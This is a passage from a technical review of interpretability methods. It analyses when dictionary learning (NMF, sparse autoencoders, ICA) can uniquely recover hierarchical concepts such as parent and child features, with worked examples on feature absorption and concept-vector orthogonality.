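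These are the only solutions with three nonnegative atoms, except that t can differ between dogs and cats. The unspecified animal is zero on the last two entries, so some atom must be a multiple of p. The dog input is zero on the third entry, so only atoms that are also zero there can contribute to it, and one of them must have a positive second entry. Up to scale, that atom is c₁ + tp, where t is at most 1 because a larger t would make the coefficient of p negative. The same argument applies to the cat.

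Every solution therefore contains p. The data determine the direction of "animal" exactly, but not whether "animal" is active on a dog. A researcher could recover the right parent atom and still be wrong about which inputs it is active on, and so about the hierarchy.

A sparsity penalty breaks the tie in favour of absorption. A penalty that counts active coefficients falls only when t reaches 1, where the total drops from five to three, whereas an ℓ₁ penalty falls with every increase in t.

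Minimum volume makes the same choice. Under the constraint that each atom's coefficients sum to one across inputs, the parent's coefficients here add up to 1 + 2(1 − t) = 3 − 2t, so its rescaled atom is (3 − 2t)p, while the children's atoms need no rescaling. This gives

det(DᵀD) = (3 − 2t)²

which falls from 9 for nested coding to 1 for absorption. At t = 1 each atom appears alone in one input, so the absorbed codes are separable and the uniqueness theorem for minimum volume applies to them. It guarantees that the absorbed dictionary is the only minimizer. Leplat, Hien and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Beta Divergences*, state the theorem for two other normalizations as well, and in this example both lead to the same dictionary. If the network really uses nested coding, minimum-volume NMF has a unique answer here and it is wrong.

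### Absorption in trained autoencoders

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon and linked it to hierarchy with a controlled experiment. They assigned four concepts to orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four atoms. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed only the co-occurrence of two concepts, so that one present in 5% of inputs (the child) appeared only with one present in 25% (the parent). The SAE learned one atom for the parent and another for the parent plus the child, and the parent atom did not activate on inputs containing the child. It still recovered the other two concepts perfectly. The child was as common as before, so its rarity cannot explain the change.

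Their appendix proves that the SAE's loss rewards this. It considers a parent f₁ and a child f₂, orthogonal and of unit length, and a family of SAEs indexed by δ between 0 and 1. The atoms are f₁ and f₂ + δf₁. The encoder detects the parent with the vector f₁ − δf₂, so the parent's coefficient is 1 on parent-only inputs and 1 − δ when both are present. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average sum of coefficients is

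p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both concepts are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is. Any increase in δ lowers this sum. Chanin and colleagues do not cite the NMF theorem, but comparing the two proofs shows that they use the same substitution, with δ in place of t. Gillis and Rajkó's version establishes that the data permit the change, and Chanin and colleagues' version establishes that the ℓ₁ penalty favours it.

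The incentive is usually smaller than in this proof, where the child's atom grows longer as δ increases and so needs a smaller coefficient. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing all atoms at unit length. The sum of coefficients on a child's input is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1. The sum still decreases throughout, so the conclusion holds.

The proof also compares only SAEs within one family, so another dictionary might do better. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* cites a stronger theorem from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. Under that theorem, for two nested concepts and a code chosen optimally for each input, the best dictionary overall has one atom on the parent and one on the joint direction.

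*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming how the data arose. It derives a condition that any local optimum of ℓ₁ dictionary learning must satisfy. The condition uses a rescaled version of the child's coefficient, which is the coefficient minus its mean, divided by the distance from the mean down to the minimum. If the parent and child atoms are at an angle θ, then −cos θ must lie within the range that the rescaled coefficient covers on inputs where the parent is inactive. If the child is never active on those inputs, the range shrinks to the single value −1, so cos θ = 1 and the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore has no two distinct atoms that obey activation implication, and a search for such pairs in a standard SAE would find none if its dictionary were perfectly optimized.

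Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of atoms. This agrees with the theory, but a single token on which the child is active without the parent can be enough for a pair to satisfy the condition, and a large text sample is likely to include one. Applying the same SAE to French Wikipedia, which is unlike its training data, was more informative. There, an atom for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical atom was, so the two formed a parent and child that did not exist on the original data. Whether one atom's activity implies another's therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network.

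In real language models, Chanin and colleagues studied atoms that detect a token's first letter, which can be checked against the token's spelling. One atom in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B detected tokens starting with S quite well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. However, it did not activate on "short", where an atom for the word "short" activated instead. This second atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction learned by a linear classifier, about a fifth of the first atom's similarity. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

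Setting the "short" atom's coefficient to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but deleting the atom had no significant effect if the S direction was first removed from it. The model therefore uses the S direction on "short", which is a reason to regard "starts with S" as active there and the silence of its atom as an SAE error. Activations alone cannot provide this evidence, because every t in the example produces the same activations. The evidence is not conclusive, since a network could also store "short" as a single direction that happens to include an S component.

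They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the main atoms are completely inactive and one other atom clearly dominates. Other measurements also count "soft" absorption, where the parent is only weakened. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption more broadly, as occurring whenever the parent's atom is inactive on a part of the child concept that has positive probability.

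The algebra predicts weakened parents when concept strengths vary. The substitution fits exactly only up to the smallest ratio of parent strength to child strength, so complete absorption reduces accuracy if the parent is sometimes faint. In another of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the parent's strength varied around 1 while the child's stayed at 1. For parent strengths of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75, the parent's atom had coefficients of 0.22, 0.12 and 0. These coefficients match t = 0.78 almost perfectly. Subtracting 0.78 from the first two strengths gives 0.22 and 0.12, and the third difference is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. The child's coefficient was about 1.27, the length of c + 0.78p.

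Absorption requires an encoder that suppresses the parent when the child is present and a decoder that does not. A companion blog post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, therefore made the encoder and decoder share the same vectors, which removed absorption in simulations with as many atoms as concepts. The follow-up post *Broken Latents* reports that absorption still seemed to occur in SAEs with shared vectors trained on Gemma 2 2B, and that sharing vectors also fails in simulations with fewer atoms than concepts. Another proposed remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which makes a small group of atoms reconstruct the input on its own.

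The strongest evidence against treating absorption as inevitable comes from *A Dominant Diffuse Phase*. It varied the share of concepts that belonged to nested pairs from none to all, and looked for atoms close to a blend of two true ones. It found none in 200 fits, or in 3,300 more with the optimizer that SAE researchers normally use. But these SAEs missed nearly all the individual concepts, so there was little for a child to absorb. Nested children also appeared in only one input in 1,024, so absorption would barely improve the training objective. The result shows that training may miss the best dictionary, but it is weak evidence about SAEs that do recover recognizable concepts.

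### When a parent atom replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for when "absorption" gives a code with a lower objective value. In its theory, absorption means that the parent atom replaces the children, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' experiments the children take over from the parent.

Their model has a parent direction v of unit length and child atoms uᵢ = v + αrᵢ. The vectors rᵢ have unit length and are orthogonal to v and to each other, and α measures how much is specific to each child. An input with k active children is the sum of their atoms:

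x = kv + α × (the sum of the k active rᵢ)

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active atom. Coding each child separately is exact and costs λk. Using only the parent atom, with coefficient k, leaves an error of α²k and costs α²k + λ in total. The parent is at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children, 0.375 with three and 0.3125 with five, and it approaches 0.25 as k grows. With one active child there is no threshold, because both codes use a single atom and only the child's atom fits exactly. This limits how widely the formula applies, because siblings in a taxonomy usually exclude each other. An animal that is a dog is not also a cat, so the formula suits a passage that mentions apples, bananas and pears better than it suits a single animal.

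The child atoms in this model contain the parent's direction. With α = 1, they are the absorbed atoms p + c₁ and p + c₂ from the three-input example. So the child coding of Zhang and colleagues is a form of the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe. Nested coding, with v and the separate rᵢ as atoms, would also fit exactly, but it needs k + 1 active atoms. Its loss is therefore always λ higher than child coding's and never the lowest of the three.

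In synthetic data, the observed switch from children to parent was within 5.3% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. This test directly compared the losses of the two prescribed codes, so it mainly confirms the algebra and that the most common k can stand in for a mixture of values. Trained TopK SAEs, a harder test, switched within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the differences between children.

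The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-160m, is more mixed. In a preregistered test on 50 word families from WordNet, Zhang and colleagues predicted that families with a higher estimated threshold would less often have one atom that is the most active for all their members, with a rank correlation of −0.6 or below. The observed correlation was +0.41. They attribute the failure to family size, which affects how often one atom is the most active for every member by chance. A repetition on the larger Pythia-410m also failed.

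They then developed a different statistic on the same families, which measures how closely the SAE's atoms match the parent's direction, minus the average match for the children. After controlling for family size, its correlation with the estimated threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They fixed the procedure before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Families with randomly swapped siblings did not reproduce these values.

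The new families make it unlikely that the second result came from searching for a statistic that works. The result still supports a weaker claim than the original prediction, because it concerns the dictionary's geometry, not which atoms are active. The theory is also about the number of children active at once, while the estimated threshold uses family size. Adding the parent's direction to the model's activations changed the model's output by the same median amount as adding a child's direction, so this intervention cannot distinguish the parent from its children. Zhang and colleagues note that their theorem does not predict the gaps in a concept's activity that Chanin and colleagues measured.

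### Implications with rare exceptions

Real concepts usually violate activation implication in some inputs, and these exceptions can restore exact uniqueness. If the three-input example also includes an input with c₁ alone and one with c₂ alone, every atom appears by itself in some input. Each atom also has an entry that only it affects, so both factors are separable and the nested dictionary is the only exact NMF with three atoms. With unlimited noiseless data, this holds however rare the exceptions are.

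With noise, how often the child occurs without its parent matters a great deal. Suppose "dog" occurs without "animal" in 1% of its inputs, and the dictionary contains the absorbed atom p + c₁ instead of c₁. The dictionary still fits the other 99% exactly. On the 1%, the closest fit is half of p + c₁, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. Averaged over all dog inputs, the error is 0.005, or about 0.25% of their mean squared length. An error that small would be easy to miss next to the SAE errors in Korznikov and colleagues' harder simulation.

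A sparsity penalty can then outweigh the exceptions. Let ε be the share of the child's inputs that lack the parent, and let the loss be the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. If we mix a small amount t of the parent into the child's atom and keep the atom at unit length, the penalty falls by about λt on each ordinary input, while the error rises by about t² on each exception. For small t, the best value is roughly

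t ≈ λ(1 − ε)/(2ε).

Some absorption therefore always lowers the loss, and the optimal amount grows quickly as exceptions become rare. With λ = 0.01, minimizing the loss over t without the small-t approximation gives t ≈ 0.09 when the implication holds 95% of the time and t ≈ 0.4 when it holds 99% of the time. Doubling λ in the 99% case makes complete absorption optimal. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found the same dependence on the penalty in trained SAEs, though absorption was stronger than in this calculation. When the implication held 95% of the time and both concepts were present, the parent's atom activated at 0.61 with an ℓ₁ coefficient of 0.005 and was inactive with a coefficient of 0.02.

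Noise can also produce false exceptions. If the parent's contribution is sometimes too faint to detect, an input may seem to contain the child without the parent, even though the child always implies the parent. A corner-finding algorithm would treat that input as a pure example of the child. Barbarino and colleagues' guarantee for noisy data doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the noise is small on every input. Even a clear exception may be hard to interpret. The word "dog" in "hot dog" occurs without an animal, but the network may represent it as a different concept.

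Even so, a few clear exceptions would do more to separate the candidate dictionaries than a much larger sample of ordinary dogs.

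## Finding the parent's direction from its children

In the three-input example, one input contained an unspecified animal, and it fixed the direction of the "animal" atom. Real data may have no such input. If every sentence about an animal names exactly one species, the data contain only the totals

uᵢ = p + cᵢ,  i = 1, …, K

where p is the parent's atom and cᵢ is the refinement that child i adds to it. For any vector v,

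uᵢ = (p − v) + (cᵢ + v)

so we can move v from the parent to all its children without changing a single input. This ambiguity is larger than the one in the previous section, where only multiples of the parent's own direction could move. The totals still determine the differences between siblings, because c₁ − c₂ = u₁ − u₂, but without further assumptions they place no restriction on p. If v = p, the parent vanishes and each child becomes a single atom. A sparsity penalty favours that solution, since it needs one active atom per input instead of two.

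### Deriving orthogonality from how a concept vector should act

A natural extra assumption is that the parent is orthogonal to its refinements. Park, Choe and colleagues derive this from the expected effect of adding a concept's vector to a model's activations. They work at the final layer of a language model, where each token y has a vector g(y), and the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ are x · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). They first centre and whiten the token vectors so that they have equal variance in every direction.

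In Park and colleagues' framework, a concept corresponds to a set of tokens, and a child's set lies inside its parent's. Adding the "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "cat". If e is the unit vector in the "animal" direction, this requires e · g(dog) = e · g(cat), so all animal words have the same inner product b with e. By the same argument, all other words share one inner product with e, and a suitable choice of origin makes it zero. The concept's vector is then e scaled to length b. If several vectors qualify, Park and colleagues take the one with the largest b.

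Now subtract the "animal" vector from the "mammal" vector. The difference has the same inner product with all mammals and a lower one with all other animals. Among animal words, adding it therefore changes only the odds between mammals and the rest. Adding the "animal" vector must leave those odds alone. Their inner product makes concepts orthogonal when one can change without affecting the other, so the "animal" vector is orthogonal to the difference. In the notation used here,

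p · cᵢ = 0, or equivalently p · uᵢ = ‖p‖².

The derivation starts from a list of which words are animals and which are not, but a method that receives only activations has no such list.

### Evidence from WordNet

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, using the token vectors of Gemma-2B. For each category, they used a form of linear discriminant analysis to find a direction along which the category's words have similar values, far from those of other words. When they fitted the direction to 70% of a category's words, the other 30% had values near 1, as predicted, and random words had values near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the token vectors among the words.

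They then measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between child and parent. It was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy, and far from zero when they substituted a random category for the parent. This control rules out the explanation that the cosines are near zero only because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. If the parent and child vectors were unrelated, the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference would be about −0.71.

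Shuffled token vectors were a harder control because they also gave cosines near zero. This happens when a child's words are a subset of its parent's. Suppose the parent has N words, and the token vectors are random and mutually orthogonal, each with squared length d. The mean of the parent's words has squared length d/N. Its inner product with the mean of any subset of those words is also d/N, so the difference between the two means is orthogonal to the parent's mean, whatever the words are. To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category. The cosines from shuffled vectors then moved to about −0.2, while those from the real vectors stayed near zero. This comparison is the main evidence that meaning contributes to the orthogonality.

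They also found that adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so individual word pairs do shift. The test is also weaker than it sounds, because at the final layer the change in log-odds is just an inner product between the added vector and the token vectors, which is the same in every context.

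The results on LLaMA-3-8B were similar. However, orthogonality fails in Gemma without whitening, and the whitening step uses the token vectors of the final layer. Park and colleagues leave open which inner product is right for internal layers, where researchers often train SAEs.

### Challenges to the evidence

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make the sharpest criticism in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an expanded version of the blog post on feelings and nonsense. They ran the original code on categories made of random objects and on random, untrained token vectors, and found the same geometry. "Joy" and "sadness" were also roughly orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

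Golechha and colleagues attribute this to whitening. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all token vectors orthogonal, and any hierarchy then satisfies the theorem. In their example, the tokens a, b and c belong to an arbitrary category, "bleggs", and a is also a "lant". The mean of the three bleggs is orthogonal to the difference between a and that mean. (They write the parent as the sum of its tokens, but the identity requires the mean.) The argument is only approximate for Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions. The argument also relies on the same subset effect that the separate 70% samples were meant to remove, so it does not fully explain the WordNet result. Still, it makes a cosine near zero weak evidence for any particular parent.

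Word co-occurrence could also explain part of the geometry. In Nava and Wyart's idealized model, the inner product between two word vectors depends only on the distance between the words in the WordNet tree. Two siblings are equally far from their parent, so the parent's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the siblings' vectors.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) reports a more recent test that found no orthogonality. It used mathematical concepts, where definitions settle which concept includes which. Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to two language models' activations on texts about 32 structures, such as groups and rings. The cosine that should be zero under orthogonality was about −0.67 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. By this measure, parents' vectors were hardly more related to their children's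 than random concepts' vectors were.

The models did represent inclusion in some form. For example, it is true that the integers form an abelian group, while it is a near miss to say that the symmetric group S₃ does, because S₃ is a group but not abelian. A linear classifier trained on the models' activations ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger. This does not refute the WordNet result, which concerns single words at the final layer, but it is a reason not to assume that concepts spread over a whole text have the same geometry.

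### Orthogonality leaves more than one parent

Suppose the orthogonality is real. It still does not determine the parent, as two children in three dimensions are enough to show. Let

u₁ = (1, 1, 0),  u₂ = (1, 0, 1)

and require p, c₁ and c₂ to be mutually orthogonal. This is more than Park and colleagues' theorem provides, since it does not make sibling refinements orthogonal to each other. The first two conditions are p · u₁ = p · u₂ = ‖p‖². The third is

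c₁ · c₂ = (u₁ − p) · (u₂ − p) = u₁ · u₂ − ‖p‖² = 0

and u₁ · u₂ = 1, so p has length 1. Writing p = (a, b, c) gives a + b = 1, a + c = 1 and a² + b² + c² = 1. Substituting b = c = 1 − a into the last equation gives

3a² − 4a + 1 = (3a − 1)(a − 1) = 0

which has two solutions:

| Parent p | c₁ = u₁ − p | c₂ = u₂ − p |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 1/3, −2/3) | (2/3, −2/3, 1/3) |

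The vectors in the first row are orthogonal. Those in the second are too, since p · c₁ = (2 + 2 − 4)/9, p · c₂ = (2 − 4 + 2)/9 and c₁ · c₂ = (4 − 2 − 2)/9 are all zero. All six vectors have length 1, so neither orthogonality nor length distinguishes the two solutions. The two parents are about 71° apart and are mirror images in the plane through u₁, u₂ and the origin. Reflection in that plane leaves both totals unchanged and preserves all lengths and angles, so no condition on lengths and angles can distinguish the solutions.

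The ambiguity grows with the number of dimensions. With K ≥ 2 linearly independent children in d dimensions, mutual orthogonality fixes the component of p in the span of the children and the length of the remaining component. That remaining component can point in any direction in the (d − K)-dimensional space orthogonal to the children, so the candidates for p form a sphere of dimension d − K − 1. This sphere has dimension 0 in the example, where it consists of two points, and dimension 2,037 for ten children in 2,048 dimensions.

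The sphere gets smaller as children are added. If the parent and all refinements have equal length, the cosine between two opposite candidates is (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is 0.33 for two children, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. So a parent with many children may be nearly determined, provided that the refinements are mutually orthogonal. Three or more children allow a partial test of this condition, because uᵢ · uⱼ must then be the same for every pair.

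If we require only that the parent be orthogonal to each refinement, as in the theorem, the set of candidates gains a dimension. In the example, the candidates form a circle that contains both solutions above, as well as the zero vector and (1, ½, ½). The longest vector on the circle is (1, ½, ½), so applying Park and colleagues' preference for the largest b to these two totals alone would select it as the parent instead of either solution above.

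This also assumes the inner product is fixed in advance. Any linearly independent vectors are orthogonal under some inner product, so a researcher who could choose the inner product freely could make almost any shifted parent pass the test.

### Inputs that reveal the parent

One parent-only input resolves the ambiguity if the parent is as strong there as on its children's inputs, because the activation vector is then p. If the strength differs, the input gives only the parent's direction. Orthogonality can then determine the length, because p must be the projection of each uᵢ onto that direction. For example, an input of (2, 0, 0) gives the direction (1, 0, 0), and projecting either uᵢ onto it gives p = (1, 0, 0). Orthogonality also determines how much of the parent's direction belongs in the child's atom, which parent-only inputs do not determine.

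Inputs with two children can work as well. Suppose a sentence mentions a dog and a cat, and the network adds the "animal" vector once. Then

x = p + c₁ + c₂ = u₁ + u₂ − p

and so p = u₁ + u₂ − x. If the true parent is (1, 0, 0), the activation vector is (1, 1, 1), and the formula gives (2, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 0). If the true parent is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), the activation vector is (5/3, 1/3, 1/3). A single sentence of this kind can therefore decide between the two.

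If the network instead adds the parent once for each child, the activation vector is u₁ + u₂ = (2, 1, 1) for both parents, and the sentence adds no information. The model by Zhang and colleagues in the previous section makes this assumption. In general, if an input has k children and the parent's coefficient is a,

x = u₁ + … + uₖ − (k − a)p.

Such inputs reveal the direction of p whenever a differs from k, but its length only if a is known.

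We can check which case applies by comparing x with u₁ + u₂, the sum of the children's totals. If they are equal, the input is uninformative. Otherwise, u₁ + u₂ − x should point along the same line for every pair of siblings. Ten children give 45 pairs, so this is a demanding test. If the directions vary between pairs, something other than a shared parent is involved, such as a separate concept for pets that appears when dogs and cats occur together.

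Since siblings usually exclude each other, these inputs would have to be passages or images with several objects. The SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which is based on Park and colleagues' geometry, can't use such inputs because it allows only one child per active parent.

### Choosing a parent by convention

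Without such inputs, the simplest rule that always returns a single parent is to take the mean of the children, which is (1, ½, ½) in the example. This assumes that the refinements sum to zero (c₁ + … + c_K = 0). It also makes the parent depend on which children the data include and how often. If dogs are three times as common as cats, averaging over inputs gives (1, ¾, ¼), even though the network is the same. If the refinements are mutually orthogonal and as long as the parent, the mean's cosine with the true parent is √(K/(K + 1)), which rises from 0.82 for two children to 0.95 for ten.

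A mean also contains whatever else the inputs share, such as their language or style, so researchers usually subtract a baseline. This assumes that the baseline contains everything the children share apart from the parent. Gangloff projected texts about a child concept onto its parent's vector and onto an unrelated concept's vector, and scaled each result so that texts about the target concept would score 1. In one model, the scores were 0.98 for the parent and 0.91 for the unrelated concept when the baseline was non-mathematical texts, and 0.76 and −0.03 when it was the average over all the mathematical concepts. The second baseline separates parents from unrelated concepts much better, but it also removes what all the mathematical concepts share, which is what a "mathematics" parent would represent.

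If neither the parent nor the refinements can have negative entries, no entry of p can exceed the smallest corresponding entry among the children. In the example, this leaves p = (a, 0, 0) with a between 0 and 1, so every nonzero parent has the same direction. Choosing the largest parent gives (1, 0, 0), and so does requiring a nonzero parent to be orthogonal to its refinements. Choosing the largest parent assumes that, for each entry, at least one child adds nothing to the parent's value. Nonnegativity is a poor assumption for a residual stream, which has values of both signs.

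## Linear independent component analysis and dependent concepts

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the coefficient of one concept carries no information about the coefficients of the others. It does not restrict the signs or angles of atoms. In signal processing, engineers use it to separate voices recorded by several microphones, each of which picks up a different mixture. In a network, the neurons correspond to the microphones and the concepts to the voices. The model is still x = Dz, and the basic theory assumes that D is square and invertible, so there are as many atoms as dimensions. However, the coefficients of a parent concept and its child are not independent.

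### Whitening leaves an unknown rotation

Scale is a harmless ambiguity, so we can assume that each coefficient has mean zero and variance one. Independent coefficients are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix of z is the identity and that of x is Σ = DDᵀ. We can estimate Σ from the data. Whitening the activations, here by multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2), gives

Σ^(−1/2)x = Uz, where U = Σ^(−1/2)D and UUᵀ = I.

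The unknown matrix U is therefore a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A dictionary of 100 atoms in 100 dimensions has 10,000 entries. The covariance matrix supplies 5,050 distinct numbers, which leaves the 4,950 angles of the rotation undetermined.

If the coefficients are Gaussian, no amount of data can determine these angles. The density of independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the length of z, so rotating z does not change it. Two Gaussian concepts can therefore be replaced by any rotated pair, whose coefficients are also independent standard Gaussians.

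For other distributions, rotation is detectable because, by the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a Gaussian. If two independent coefficients both have excess kurtosis κ, the mixture z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ has excess kurtosis κ(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ), which falls to κ/2 at 45°. An algorithm can therefore look for the rotation that makes its outputs as non-Gaussian as possible.

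### Comon's theorem

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defines ICA as the search for a linear transformation that minimizes the statistical dependence between its outputs. Its uniqueness theorem states that if x = Dz, where D is invertible and the coefficients z are independent with at most one Gaussian, then D is unique up to the order and scale of its columns. The theorem builds on work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

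Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for smooth densities, which becomes simpler still with two concepts. Let f₁ and f₂ be the logarithms of the densities of z₁ and z₂, and suppose that rotating the pair by an angle θ produces another independent pair (y₁, y₂). The log-density of the new pair is

f₁(y₁ cos θ − y₂ sin θ) + f₂(y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ).

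Since y₁ and y₂ are independent, this must be a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero:

cos θ sin θ · [f₂″(z₂) − f₁″(z₁)] = 0.

Either θ is a multiple of 90°, which only reorders the concepts or flips their signs, or f₁″(z₁) = f₂″(z₂) for all values of z₁ and z₂. In the second case, both sides must be constant because z₁ and z₂ can vary separately. A log-density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both concepts are Gaussian. A single Gaussian concept does not prevent recovery, because the rotation ambiguity requires two.

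Concept coefficients are usually zero and occasionally large, which is far from Gaussian, so the doubtful assumption for a network is independence.

### Re-descriptions that both assumptions allow

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show that Comon's theorem and many other uniqueness results have the same structure. Consider a re-description τ, a function that replaces each code z with another code τ(z). It can cause an ambiguity only if it meets two requirements:

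- Some allowed mixing map turns the new codes into the same activations. (The mixing map is the function from concept values to activations, which is multiplication by D in a linear model.)
- The new codes have an allowed distribution.

Under their intersection theorem, the concepts are identifiable up to harmless changes, such as reordering, if every re-description that meets both requirements is harmless. The theorem assumes that the mixing map is continuous and sends different codes to different activation vectors, although it also covers some kinds of noise. The allowed concept distributions must also cover the whole space of codes and assign probability zero to the same sets of codes. The converse follows immediately, because a harmful re-description that meets both requirements gives a second explanation of the same data.

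For linear ICA, the argument has three steps:

1. Both the old and the new mixing maps are linear and invertible, so τ is an invertible matrix.
2. Both sets of coefficients are uncorrelated with variance one, so τ must preserve the identity covariance matrix. This leaves rotations and reflections.
3. Both sets are independent with at most one Gaussian, so by Comon's theorem only reorderings and sign flips remain.

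The same procedure explains the ambiguity in nested codes. If we drop independence and require only nonnegative coefficients and activation implication, Peng and colleagues' substitution of (z₁ + λz₂, z₂) for (z₁, z₂) meets both requirements for every λ ≥ 0. Requiring independence would exclude this substitution, since z₁ + λz₂ is correlated with z₂ whenever z₁ and z₂ are independent and λ > 0, but it would also exclude the hierarchy itself.

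### The correlation between a parent and its child

Suppose "animal" is active on half of all inputs and "dog" on half of those. If the concepts were independent, they would be active together with probability ½ × ¼ = 1/8. The actual probability is 1/4, since every dog is an animal. With coefficients of 0 or 1, the covariance is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 and the variances are 1/4 and 3/16, so the correlation is

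(1/8) / √(1/4 × 3/16) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

If the parent has probability p and the child has probability q given the parent, the correlation is √(q(1 − p)/(1 − pq)). It is zero only if the child never occurs or the parent is always active. Making both concepts rare doesn't remove the correlation, because it approaches √q as p approaches zero. A child that is active on a quarter of a rare parent's inputs has a correlation of about 0.5 with it.

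When coefficients vary in strength, the correlation between "dog" and "animal" can happen to be zero, for instance if "animal" is weaker on dogs than on other animals. The concepts are still dependent, because "animal" is always active when "dog" is.

### What an ICA algorithm returns for nested concepts

An algorithm that starts by whitening always returns uncorrelated coefficients. The true coefficients here have a correlation of 0.58, so such an algorithm cannot return them, no matter how much data it has. Its output depends on how it measures non-Gaussianity or dependence.

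The example is small enough to solve exactly. Half the inputs contain no animal, a quarter contain an unspecified animal and a quarter contain a dog. The true atoms are d₁ for "animal" and d₂ for "dog". The table compares three criteria that ICA methods could use. The first chooses the rotation with the largest sum of squared excess kurtoses. The second finds the most skewed direction and then the direction uncorrelated with it. The third skips whitening and minimizes the mutual information between the coefficients, which is zero only if they are independent.

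| Criterion | Atoms | Code of an unspecified animal | Code of a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| (True dictionary) | d₁, d₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Kurtosis | d₁ + ½d₂, d₂ | (1, −½) | (1, ½) |
| Skewness | d₁, d₂ + ⅔d₁ | (1, 0) | (⅓, 1) |
| Mutual information | d₁, d₂ + d₁ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

All four dictionaries fit perfectly, but the criteria select different ones, and none selects the true atoms. If the two concepts had the same frequencies but were independent, every criterion would select the true atoms.

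Kurtosis finds the correct "dog" direction, but its parent atom is the average of all animal inputs, and the second coefficient contrasts dogs with other animals. This result depends on dogs being exactly half of the animals. At other rates, the best rotation generally shifts and both atoms become mixtures. Skewness produces partial absorption, though the direction that detects animals other than dogs is equally skewed, so the search could also have started there. Minimizing mutual information produces complete absorption, because "dog" and "animal other than a dog" share only 0.12 bits of information, versus 0.31 for the true pair. A preference for independence can therefore cause absorption, just as sparsity penalties and minimum volume can.

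The kurtosis solution resembles what ICA does with linear cause and effect. If the child's coefficient is b times the parent's plus an independent remainder e, then

x = z₁d₁ + (bz₁ + e)d₂ = z₁(d₁ + bd₂) + e·d₂

and ICA correctly recovers z₁ and e, but not the child's coefficient. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe how researchers use such remainders to reconstruct causal links between variables that they observe directly. In a network, the concepts are hidden behind the unknown dictionary. If the matrix B holds the causal coefficients, ICA recovers the product D(I − B)⁻¹, and many combinations of dictionary and causal links give the same product.

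### Weakening independence

Several researchers have asked how dependent the coefficients can be before ICA fails to recover them. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) replaces the independence assumption with restrictions on higher-order moments or cumulants, which generalize skewness and kurtosis to several variables. These restrictions allow, for example, coefficients whose variances rise and fall together.

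Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, find the limit of this approach. Under their condition, pairwise mean independence, knowing one coefficient never changes the expected value of another, though it may change the other's variance or other features. They prove that the dictionary is still identifiable for sufficiently general distributions that satisfy this condition. If the condition fails in one direction for a single pair, the dictionary is generally no longer identifiable from the cumulants.

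The qualification "sufficiently general" excludes some simple cases. If two coefficients are uniformly distributed over a square, rotating the square by 45° gives a diamond that also satisfies pairwise mean independence, so the condition cannot distinguish the two descriptions. One sufficient requirement is that all coefficients have different excess kurtoses after scaling to variance one.

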